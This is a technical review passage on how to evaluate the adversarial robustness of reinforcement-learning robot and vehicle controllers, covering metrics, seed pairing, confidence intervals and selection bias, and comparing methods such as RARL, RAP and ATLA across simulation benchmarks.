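| Score | Definition | What it can hide |
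|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | Average return with nothing perturbed | Every weakness that only an attack exposes |
| Return under one attacker | Average return under a named attacker and budget | Weaknesses that this attacker doesn't look for |
| Worst across attackers | The lowest of those averages | Results under the other attackers, and bad luck in the lowest one |
| Area under the return-against-ε curve (AUC-ε) | Return averaged over a range of budgets | The budget at which the controller collapses |
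| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average return over the worst episodes, such as the worst 5% | Performance in all other episodes |
| Constraint-violation rate | Share of steps in which the machine breaks a safety limit | How serious each violation is, and whether the machine did its job |

If $J(\epsilon)$ is the return under attack with budget $\epsilon$, the normalised area is

$$\text{AUC-}\epsilon=\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}\,J(0)}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}J(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon,$$

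so a score of 1 means no loss on average. Suppose controller A loses return steadily and has half its normal score left at a budget of 0.05. Controller B keeps its full score up to 0.025, then falls in a straight line to zero at 0.05. Both have an AUC-ε of 0.75. If the real sensors are never off by more than 0.025, B is the better choice, and if their errors reach 0.05, B is useless. A plot of the curve shows this at a glance, so the area should never appear without it.

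CVaR can distinguish controllers that have the same average score. On the cart and pole, a controller that always lasts 475 steps has the same average as one that lasts 500 steps in 95% of episodes and fails immediately in the rest, but their CVaRs at 5% are 475 and 0, respectively. However, the score depends on very few episodes. In a 50-episode test, the worst 5% is only two or three episodes, and the unreliable controller has an 8% chance of not failing at all.

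For a robustness claim, the natural main result is the worst score across attackers, reported alongside the nominal return. Neither measures safety, which needs a separate score.

### High return, low safety

A tester who looks only at return can mistake an unsafe controller for a robust one, as the February 2026 attack on safe-reinforcement-learning controllers shows. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, Fan and colleagues counted one unit of safety cost for every step in which the car exceeded 10 km/h. Without an attack, the controller earned a return of 256.5 with an average cost of 0.01 per episode. Under attack at three increasing budgets, its return was 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7. At the largest budget, it had lost only 4% of its return, but its average cost had risen to 11.93.

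On a task where a drone flies along a corridor, average return even improved as the budget grew, from 829 to 964, while cost rose from 9 to 256 out of a possible 300.

Total cost can mislead too, because an episode that ends early leaves less time for violations. When a drone had to fly in circles, the attack raised the share of steps with a violation from 9% at the smallest budget to 26% at a much larger one, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. A drone that breaks the limit in 9% of 300 steps has a cost of about 27. One that breaks it in 26% of steps and crashes after 80 has a cost of about 21, which looks like an improvement. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate per step,

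$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ and $T_i$ its length, together with the rate of early endings. Another option is to count every step that the machine never reached as a violation.

With a 10 km/h limit, even the violation rate doesn't distinguish a car at 10.1 km/h from one at 60 km/h. Where severity matters, the tester should also record the largest excess over the limit.

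### Poor controllers that look robust

*RoAd-RL*, the attack-and-defence library from June 2026, contains an example of a misleading ratio. Its benchmark uses six trained controllers, three for LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad, and three for a simulated highway. For each task, one controller was trained with PPO, one with SAC and one with DQN, which learns to predict the return from each available command. The benchmark tests every controller with no attack and under three gradient attacks, each with no defence and with seven defence settings, for 192 combinations. Each combination runs at five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

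*RoAd-RL* warns against reading the PPO lander's AUC-ε scores as robustness. The scores were 1.28, 1.43 and 1.47 under the three attacks, which taken literally means that the lander performed up to 47% better when attacked. The controller was poor to begin with. Its best average over any 200 training episodes was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN, and *RoAd-RL* describes it as close to random. Small perturbations sometimes improved its return by accident.

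The training set-up probably contributed, because all the controllers used default settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, gives an example on the same task, LunarLander. A DQN controller with settings tuned for another environment looked much worse than a supposedly new method, but improved greatly when retuned for LunarLander.

The ratio is also unstable when the normal score is near zero. With one defence, the PPO lander's AUC-ε was −16.6. An average return of −200 gives a ratio of −0.7 for a controller that normally scores 273, but −16.7 for one that normally scores 12. If the normal score is negative, more damage raises the ratio.

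The remedy is to report raw returns, and to put any normalised score on a scale that is the same for both controllers:

$$\frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{ref}}-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a controller that acts at random, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the return of a good reference controller. Fan and colleagues left one of their defended drone controllers out of a comparison because its return without an attack was near zero.

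### Defences that do more harm than the attack

In the same benchmark, several defences damaged performance more than the attacks did. All of them alter the readings before the controller receives them. Temporal smoothing averages the last three readings, feature squeezing rounds them coarsely, outlier clipping cuts back unusual values, and the detector replaces suspicious readings with the last one it classified as clean.

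| Controller and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

With the detector, the DQN lander scored between −2.02 and −2.03 under all three attacks, so the damage must come from the detector itself. A plausible explanation is that a falling spacecraft's true readings change so quickly that the detector mistakes them for attacks, leaving the controller to steer by old information. On the highway, the attacks did not affect the SAC controller, but smoothing reduced its score by almost half. A developer would therefore have recommended smoothing after testing these defences only on the lander, but rejected it after testing them only on the highway.

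The gain from smoothing on the lander may also be overstated, because the attacks compute their false readings from the controller's network alone. An adaptive attacker would account for the averaging and push several consecutive readings in the same direction.

The PPO highway controller's results are also suspicious, because it scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence. It may be very robust, or it may issue the same command regardless of its input. Counting how often the attacks change its command would show which.

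### Episodes or training runs?

If a factory is choosing between two trained controllers, the right units are episodes, and testing each controller on more of them gives a better answer. A claim that adversarial training *produces* more robust controllers than ordinary training is about methods, so the units are training runs. Retraining with a new random seed gives a different controller, and testing one controller for longer does not show how the others would perform.

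Suppose controllers from one method differ in their true average return with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$, and a single controller's episodes vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$. With $n$ training runs and $m$ episodes for each, the standard error of the method's average satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{train}}=400$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}=500$, testing one controller for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 400, although treating the episodes as independent evidence about the method would give 16. Testing ten controllers for 50 episodes each gives a standard error of 128 with half as many episodes in total.

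Many robustness results come from only one training run. The three seeds in *RoAd-RL* vary the test episodes, not the training, so its scores describe six particular controllers rather than the methods that trained them. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack, but on only one controller from each method, so their results have the same limit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, explicitly treats its training seeds as the units and doesn't count its 200 test questions as 200 seeds.

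In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained ten controllers for HalfCheetah with the same algorithm and settings, then split them into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. That value is too small to be credible. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a test that reshuffles the runs can't give a p-value below about 0.008. The reported value came from comparing whole training curves, whose successive points are far from independent.

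The number of runs needed depends on the difference worth detecting. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose it from the error rates a tester will accept. By the usual formula, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ if each method has about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

training runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. A difference as large as $\sigma$ needs 16 runs per method, and a difference half that size needs 64.

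Testing ten controllers under a lighter attack probably supports a claim about methods better than testing one under a very heavy attack. Training the controllers often takes less compute than training the attackers. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against a single controller, and could instead have trained 232 against each of ten. Using fewer attackers per controller raises the risk of missing a weakness, but the settings that worked best on one controller are a good starting point for the next.

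### Pairing the seeds

Testers can avoid many of those runs by giving both methods the same seeds. If a seed produces a difficult series of starting positions, both controllers score lower, and the difference between them changes less than either score. The table shows made-up returns under attack for five seeds.

| Training seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 900 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 1,280 |
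| Candidate | 1,250 | 1,450 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,480 |
| Difference | 350 | 50 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Ignoring the pairs gives the average difference a standard error of 163 and a 95% confidence interval from about −180 to 580, so the candidate might be worse than the baseline. Analyzing the five paired differences gives a standard error of 57 and an interval from 42 to 358. Pairing reduces the variance of the average difference by a factor of eight, with no extra training.

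Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general formula. With standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two scores for the same seed,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average difference})=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

If two sets of scores have equal standard deviations, pairing the runs halves the variance of the difference in means when the correlation is 0.5 and cuts it to a tenth when the correlation is 0.9. Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 over 22 seeds in a simulated economy with a learned tax policy. The interval for one effect on inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

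Robot controllers may show much weaker correlations, and sharing a seed number doesn't guarantee any. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes how the benefit of sharing a seed can disappear. Suppose the candidate has a slightly larger network than the baseline, and the program uses one stream of random numbers for everything. Setting up the larger network uses more of those numbers, so the two runs draw their starting positions from different points in the stream and start in different places. Adversarial training causes the same problem, since the adversary also uses random numbers. Giving the environment a separate seed solves it. There can still be some randomness that seeds don't control, such as the order of operations on a graphics processor.

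Pairing is still a sensible default, because it leaves the variance unchanged when the correlation is zero. It does make the interval slightly wider when runs are few. With five pairs, the interval extends 2.8 standard errors on each side, compared with about 2.3 for two separate groups of five. A negative correlation would make pairing worse than using separate groups, so the tester should calculate and report the correlation.

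The perturbations can also be paired. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents this way, using the same fixed schedule of desktop interruptions for every model.

Having only five pairs also limits how small the p-value can be. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compares paired scores by flipping the signs of the differences in every possible way and counting how often the total is at least as extreme as the real one. Five differences allow 32 sign patterns, and two of them, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the example above. The p-value is therefore 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs, while six pairs can reach 0.031. The interval from 42 to 358 excludes zero only because its calculation assumes roughly normal differences.

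### Averages, trimmed averages and intervals

Controllers trained with the same method often fall into groups with different scores. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, 1,000 DQN controllers for a simple driving task averaged about −425, but most scored near −450 and a few near −250, so the average describes almost none of them.

When a few extreme scores, such as those from a single task, dominate the average, many researchers use the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for benchmarks with many tasks. On a set of 26 video games, the IQM gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median and needed fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

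The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of scores, and in robustness testing the lowest quarter may contain the failures the tester is looking for. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that some DQN landers flew off into space until the episode's time limit stopped them, and an IQM over training runs would remove them from the result. An IQM over episodes has the same problem. If a controller scores the same in every episode and an attack cuts 20% of those scores to zero, the ordinary mean falls by a fifth but the IQM doesn't change.

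Using the IQM may have affected a published ranking. Andam and colleagues report IQMs over episodes. On Walker2d under Robust Sarsa, RaC-Radial has an IQM of 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002. A spread that large would arise if about a fifth of the episodes scored near zero and the rest near 4,850. The ordinary average would then be only about 3,800. By the lowest IQM across the three attacks, RaC-Radial beats WocaR-RL + SA, another robust training method in the study, by 4,644 to 4,444. Roughly estimating the ordinary averages in the same way for both methods under all three attacks reverses the order, with a lowest average of about 3,800 for RaC-Radial and 4,300 for WocaR-RL + SA. The real episodes may be distributed differently, and checking this would require the individual returns. For a single task under attack, it is safer to report the ordinary average and CVaR, and to keep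 the IQM for summaries over many tasks.

Whichever summary the tester picks, it needs an interval. The bootstrap works for nearly all of them:

1. Take the scores of the $n$ training runs, or the $n$ paired differences.
2. Draw $n$ of them at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the summary from this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

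When a test covers several tasks, the bootstrap draws scores separately within each task, which Agarwal and colleagues call a stratified bootstrap. In their experiments on 26 games, the confidence intervals were reliable with 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3. A test on one robot has far fewer scores to draw from, so it needs more runs.

The bootstrap can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. In another example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of DQN's training runs went badly wrong. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and the bootstrap interval is then too high and too narrow. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for a reliable interval, and 30 for an accurate average.

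A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about a method's average score, though many readers assume it covers more, and it shrinks as runs are added. Someone who will train just one controller needs to know how much individual controllers vary, which a tolerance interval describes. It estimates the range that contains the scores of, say, 90% of the controllers the method produces, and it doesn't shrink to zero width however many runs there are.

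### When nothing fails

Suppose a controller survives all 300 episodes of a test. The bootstrap would give a failure rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, which is clearly wrong. A tester needs about $3/p$ episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure of probability $p$, so $n$ episodes without one leave room for a failure rate of up to roughly

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

known as the rule of three. After 300 episodes without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A robot that runs 1,000 episodes a day could then fail ten times a day.

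For small samples it is better to solve $(1-p)^n=0.05$ exactly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that an outcome which never occurs in eight training runs could still have a true rate of up to 37%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided bound, which the rule of three approximates, is 31%.

The limit applies only to the controller and conditions tested. Results from 300 episodes under random noise don't bound the failure rate under PA-AD, or the failure rate of another controller trained with the same method. They are also weak evidence in a comparison. If the candidate has no failures in 300 episodes and the baseline has three in 300, the difference could easily be chance, because two equally reliable controllers with three failures between them would have all three on the same controller a quarter of the time.

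### Winners chosen by luck

The highest or lowest of many noisy scores reflects luck as well as quality. Adversarial tests select such scores at two points, and the two selections bias the results in opposite directions.

If a tester tries many attackers and reports the controller's average score against the strongest, the controller looks slightly weaker than it is. Rerunning that attacker on fresh episodes corrects the error, which grows with the variation in the controller's returns. With 2,328 equally strong attackers and 1,000 episodes for each, the lowest average would be about 11 points too low if the returns had a standard deviation of 100, and about 165 points too low if it were 1,500. Skipping the rerun therefore penalises an erratic controller more than a steady one.

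Choosing a controller by its score under attack makes it look more robust than it is. Andam and colleagues picked controllers from a range of training settings by their nominal return. They tested these against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and dropped the ones that did badly, then ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the best controller.

One of the settings shows how this works. Their methods have a tolerance, the largest loss of return under attack that training should accept, and they tried 10%, 20% and 50%. These are the scores for RaC-SA under Robust Sarsa:

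| Robot | 10% | 20% | 50% | In the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 | 1,226 |
| Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 | 4,858 |

For each robot, the main results use the tolerance that scored highest under attack. With a 20% tolerance for every robot, the HalfCheetah score would have been 367 points lower and the Walker2d score 294 points lower. The rival methods also had a settings search and the same selection procedure, so the comparison isn't necessarily biased towards RaC-SA. However, all the scores are probably higher than a new training run would achieve.

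A buyer who will install the winning controller is right to pick the best one and only needs to score it again on new test episodes. A researcher comparing methods needs more than that, because the best of several training runs isn't typical of the method. If a method's controllers have true worst-case scores with a standard deviation of 400, the best of five will on average be about 465 points above the method's mean, and new test episodes won't remove that difference.

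Reporting the highest score reached during training, rather than the score at the end, has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that papers on the 26 video games differed in which of these they reported, and that the gap between the two scores was larger than the real difference between the methods. One method, CURL, had appeared to beat an older one called DER, but DER scored far higher than CURL when Agarwal and colleagues used the highest score for both.

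To keep selection from biasing the scores, the developer picks the settings with one set of training seeds, then trains new controllers with fresh seeds and keeps all of them, including the failures. The red team trains attackers on each new controller, uses one batch of episodes to find the strongest attacker, and scores that attacker on a second batch. Only the scores from the second batch go into the comparison.

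Choosing settings with one set of runs and scoring them on fresh seeds takes more runs, because those used for choosing don't count towards the result. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also warns that the final interval describes only the chosen settings, so it may be narrow even if noise in the first stage led to a poor choice. The guide suggests checking how stable the choice is by resampling the first-stage runs many times and picking a winner each time. Each winner is still the highest of several noisy averages, so the score should come from the fresh seeds.

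Making many comparisons can produce false positives even with fresh seeds. If none of the 192 combinations in *RoAd-RL* truly differed from its reference, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about ten of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, most simply by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 192 comparisons, the threshold would be 0.026%, and the sign-flipping test would need at least 13 pairs of training runs to reach it. Naming one main comparison before the test, such as the candidate's lead over its matched baseline under the worst attacker, requires far fewer training runs. The other results can then provide hypotheses for the next experiment.

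## Do controllers built for robustness beat matched baselines in simulation?

Controllers built for robustness usually beat ordinary ones when the simulation includes disturbances, but their advantage shrinks as the baseline is matched more closely, and in some tests it disappears. In the largest recent benchmark, the gain over the algorithm a method builds on is about 6 points, on a scale where 100 is usually an expert's score. Most of this evidence comes from tests with changed physics and random noise. Strong attacks on a controller's readings produce much larger differences.

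### One adversary or many

Several of the studies test an idea from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which argued that an error in a simulator acts on a robot like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. A controller that withstands every force up to some limit should then also cope with a slippery floor or a heavier body.

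Their method, RARL, trains a second network to push on chosen points of the robot, such as Hopper's foot. The controller $\mu$ and the adversary $\nu$ play a game with opposite goals:

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,f_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\mu(s_t),\quad f_t\sim\nu(s_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the adversary's force. Training alternates between them, improving one while the other stays fixed.

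Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO, training 50 controllers per task with the same network size and number of iterations for both methods. RARL had the higher average score on four simulated robots, even when they were tested without disturbances. But training the adversary took extra simulation, and the TRPO controllers had trained without any disturbing forces. The comparison therefore can't show whether the robots benefited from a trained adversary or from being pushed at all. Training a third group under random pushes of the same size would have answered that.

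Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that a single adversary doesn't reliably help. They give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north at a certain spot, the robot learns to lean north there, and without the wind it may fall over. Their method, RAP, trains $n$ adversaries and picks one at random for each episode, so the robot can't rely on any particular wind:

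$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\phi_i).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi_i$ are the weights of the controller and of adversary $i$, and $J$ is the expected return.

Vinitsky and colleagues made a better-matched comparison, testing RAP against plain PPO, PPO with one adversary, and PPO with domain randomisation. They chose settings by performance on one set of altered masses and frictions, then trained ten new controllers and tested them on eight further tasks. RAP was more robust than the single adversary on all three robots and about as robust as domain randomisation. Matching domain randomisation is a better result than it sounds, because RAP's adversaries could only alter the commands, while the randomised controllers had trained directly on altered masses and frictions.

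Later work has found RARL hard to train. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that RARL can be unstable even on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control.

### A cart and pole

Glossop and colleagues, whose five disturbance shapes appeared earlier, found that plain PPO and SAC did about as well overall as the robust controllers, RARL and RAP. With white noise applied to the pole, RARL and RAP were no better than PPO. RARL was slightly ahead under a steady force on the pole, while PPO did best under short shocks to the pole and under steady or periodic errors in the commands.

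All four controllers faced the same disturbances, for 25 episodes at each strength. Glossop and colleagues do not report a tuning budget, and they trained no new attackers against the finished controllers. Their score may also understate some failures, because it divides each episode's return by the episode's length. If a fall ends the episode, a pole that stays upright for 50 steps and then drops can score almost as well as one that stays up for all 250.

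In their supplementary experiments, PPO with domain randomisation did far better than plain PPO, which complicates the result. The table shows root-mean-square distance from the goal state, so lower is better. The randomised controller had trained with the widest range of pole lengths and masses.

| Test | Plain PPO | PPO with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses 1.5 times normal | 17.3 | 0.18 |
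| Length and masses 8 times normal | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Noise in readings and commands | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Random taps on the pole | 20.6 | 1.5 |

The second row lies within the training range, so the improvement there is unsurprising. But the randomised controller also reduced the error by more than 90% under taps, which were absent from its training. On a simulated quadrotor, the randomised controller never learned to follow its path as accurately as plain PPO, perhaps because the ranges were poorly tuned for the harder task.

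RARL's results depended on how hard its adversary could push. At a strength of 0.1, RARL's error under light taps was slightly higher than plain PPO's (21.7 against 20.1). At 0.5, its error under the taps fell to 8.1, and its error with the cart and pole at 1.5 times normal was 5.8, against PPO's 17.6. However, its error with nothing disturbed was 3.0, against PPO's 0.2. A tester who tried only a strength of 0.1 would conclude that adversarial training achieves nothing. RAP, whose adversary alters commands, stayed close to PPO under taps at every strength.

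Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with white noise. This rarely helped, even in tests with the same noise, and adding it to the observations ruined the controllers. Training PPO for twice as long didn't fix this. A baseline trained with the test's disturbances is therefore not always stronger than one trained without them, so a candidate should have to beat both.

### A fixed-wing aircraft

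In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) report a much larger lead for RARL. Their simulated aircraft weighs 4.9 kilograms and follows figure-of-eight paths in wind. The adversary alters six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine how the air pushes and turns the aircraft. The researchers used flight data to limit how far and how fast each coefficient can change. The table shows the average distance from the path over 1,000 flights.

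| Controller | Random changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with RARL | 2.29 m | 2.77 m |
| Classical baseline | 4.98 m | 5.96 m |

The baseline is a "switched uncertain initial condition" controller, which engineers derive from a model of the aircraft without any training, whereas the learned controller was trained for about 16 million simulated steps with altered aerodynamics. The two also had different objectives. Marquis and colleagues note that the learned controller pushed its control surfaces to their limits less often, which they attribute largely to a reward term that penalises doing so. The earlier comparison of learned and geometric drone controllers showed how much such mismatches can exaggerate one controller's advantage.

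These figures provide little evidence about robustness in any case. The learned controller follows the path more accurately, with 54% less error than the classical controller under both random and adversarial changes. But switching from random to adversarial changes raises error by about the same proportion for both, 21% for the learned controller and 20% for the classical one.

The same paper includes a much more closely matched comparison. Marquis and colleagues trained some controllers against the adversary and others under random changes with the same limits on size and speed. They trained four controllers of each kind for each length of training, and flew every controller 1,000 times.

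| Training | Iterations | Average error | Largest error in a flight, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

The adversarially trained controllers did worse than the randomly disturbed ones after 100 iterations, but after 500 their average error was 15% lower and their largest errors were 27% lower. Each of the four adversarially trained controllers had a lower average error than any of the four randomly disturbed ones. If the two kinds of training were equally good, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of one group's average errors all being lower than the other's.

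Adversarial training used twice as much simulation per iteration because it also had to train the adversary. The extra simulation probably doesn't explain the result, since the controllers trained with random disturbances became slightly less accurate between 100 and 500 iterations.

The size of the disturbances in training is a more serious difference. In an example flight, the adversary kept the coefficients near their limits most of the time, whereas random changes within the same limits will usually be smaller. The two groups therefore had the same peak disturbance, but the group trained against the adversary probably faced larger disturbances on average. The gain may come from training under stronger disturbances, whether or not an adversary chooses them. A third group, trained with the coefficients held at their limits in random directions, would separate the effect of disturbance size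 from the effect of the adversary's choices.

The test adversary had learned to disturb a classical controller, so both groups faced the same adversary and it was adapted to neither. The 2.77-metre error came from a single new controller trained for 1,000 iterations. Nobody trained a randomly disturbed controller for that long, so this error can't be compared with the 4.94 metres in the second table.

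### Twenty algorithms on 220 disturbances

The broadest evidence comes from RobustRLlib. In its main experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones under 220 configurations, nearly all of which change a physical quantity such as gravity or motor strength. They trained five controllers per method on each task and ran each controller for 20 episodes per condition, with the same episode seeds for all.

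The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest disturbance level and by 5.1 at the most severe. Their relative advantage may be just as large under severe disturbance, because both groups' scores fell, and halving both scores would also halve the gap.

The mix of online and offline methods in each group may also affect the gap. Six of the 14 robust methods learn by interacting with a simulator (online), compared with two of the six standard methods. The rest learn from recorded data (offline), and the tasks used for online and offline methods are partly different. If online methods tend to score higher, the robust group benefits from its larger share of them.

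Comparing each method with its own base algorithm avoids that problem:

| Kind of method | Lead over the six standard methods | Lead over own base algorithm | 95% interval for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule (such as ATLA) | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, altered simulation (such as RARL) | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
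| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

Each offline row compares only one method with its base, because the library has no matching base for the others. The first online row covers three methods and the second covers two. The leads in the online rows are clearly above zero, but smaller than the comparison with all six standard methods suggests.

Even these smaller leads may overstate the benefit of robust training, because each method kept its own training budget. RARL-PPO and randomised SAC trained for as many steps as their base algorithms, but the two versions of ATLA in the first row trained for longer, as described earlier. On two tasks, RARL-PPO also received an exploration bonus that plain PPO lacked, and on a reaching task randomised SAC used a different learning rate and discount factor from plain SAC. The main experiment does not include PPO with randomisation, the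 natural comparison for RARL-PPO.

The leads are differences in score under disturbance, so they include any advantage a method already had without it. Subtracting each method's lead in undisturbed runs would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

### Stated targets and combined disturbances

Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target doesn't fully predict where it does best. Among the online methods, randomised SAC, which targets changed dynamics, led under changed dynamics but also under delayed commands. ATLA-SA, which targets false readings, led under false readings but also under disturbed commands. RARL targets changed dynamics too but did not lead under them. The tests covered 22 settings on a single robot, Hopper, so different methods might lead on another robot.

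ATLA-SA's lead on false readings needs to be checked against stronger attacks. The strongest observation attack in these tests is MAD, with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, while ATLA-SA had trained against errors of up to 0.075 on Hopper. Chen and colleagues also say their attack program requires a network without memory, but they don't explain how they attacked ATLA-SA, which has a memory of 100 steps. An SA-RL attacker with its own memory would be a much stronger test.

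Chen and colleagues tested two controllers under the combined disturbances described earlier, but both were built for robustness, so the results can't show whether robust methods help. An ordinary controller might have lost even more of its normal score. The settings for the second task, in which an arm pushes an object, are also extreme. Joint damping can rise to 1,800 times normal, and link mass can range from 3% of normal to 32 times normal. Without a reference controller designed for those conditions, nobody knows how high a score is possible.

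The comparison on the drawer task is better matched in some respects. All five methods build on PPO and have the same budget of about 157 million training steps, with three training runs each. The 14 test conditions lie outside the ranges that the randomised controllers trained on. Randomised PPO opened the drawer as reliably as SPiDR-PPO but never stayed within the joint strain limit, whereas SPiDR-PPO usually did.

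The methods still differed in their exposure to disturbance and their use of the training budget. Plain PPO and RAMU-PPO, another method with a safety limit, trained on the normal drawer, while the other three trained under disturbance. ATLA-PPO split its steps between the controller and its adversary, so its controller got about half as much training as the others. In the main experiment, ATLA had more training than its baseline, so the two experiments are biased in opposite directions.

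On a simulated humanoid, the two controllers with the highest returns stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed commands.

### Controllers built on world models

A controller with a world model learns to compress camera images into a short internal description and to predict how that description will change. It learns its behaviour partly from these predictions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues attacked four such controllers, Dreamer and three of its variants, which differ mainly in what the internal description is trained to capture. The study shows how much robustness varies between designs with the same size and training budget, but it can't show whether robustness training works because none of the four has a mechanism for robustness.

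The tasks include ten for robot arms and ten for balancing, reaching and locomotion. Each score averages performance over a range of attack budgets, on a scale where 1 means full success or the maximum return. All four controllers share this scale, so a controller can't look robust just because it performs poorly without an attack. The five-attack averages below exclude random noise, which the published averages count as a sixth attack.

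| Condition | R2-Dreamer, arm tasks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, arm tasks | R2-Dreamer, other tasks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Average of five attacks | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Strongest of the five | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

On the arm tasks, Dreamer-InfoNCE is better without an attack and under random noise, but R2-Dreamer is better under all but one of the five attacks. R2-Dreamer is the most robust of the four overall. The differences between R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE are small compared with the damage the attacks do to both.

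Zhang and colleagues gave all four controllers the training settings that R2-Dreamer's developers had used. Those settings may suit R2-Dreamer better than its rivals, so sharing them does not ensure that all four were equally well tuned. They averaged each result over 20 evaluation runs. These runs measure variation between episodes, not between training runs, so a lead of 0.04 could easily change with retraining.

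Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking only part of an episode. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.75 when the attack covered the first half and 0.81 when it covered the second. They interpret this as early errors persisting in the controller's memory. But an early attack also gives a robot in a bad position more time to lose reward, even if its controller has no memory. Testing a controller without memory would show how much of the difference memory explains.

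### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because adversarial training helps most when the test disturbs the same part of the control loop as the adversary did. The aircraft controllers were trained and tested with altered aerodynamic coefficients, and the adversary helped. Most of Glossop and colleagues' tests disturbed something that RARL's adversary had not disturbed in training. On their quadrotor, RARL and RAP each outperformed plain PPO when the test used the kind of disturbance that method had trained with.

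Adversarial training is also harder to get right than ordinary training. On the aircraft, it did worse than random disturbance after 100 iterations but better after 500. On the cart and pole, whether RARL helped depended on the adversary's strength. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method by stopping training at different points or choosing different adversary strengths.

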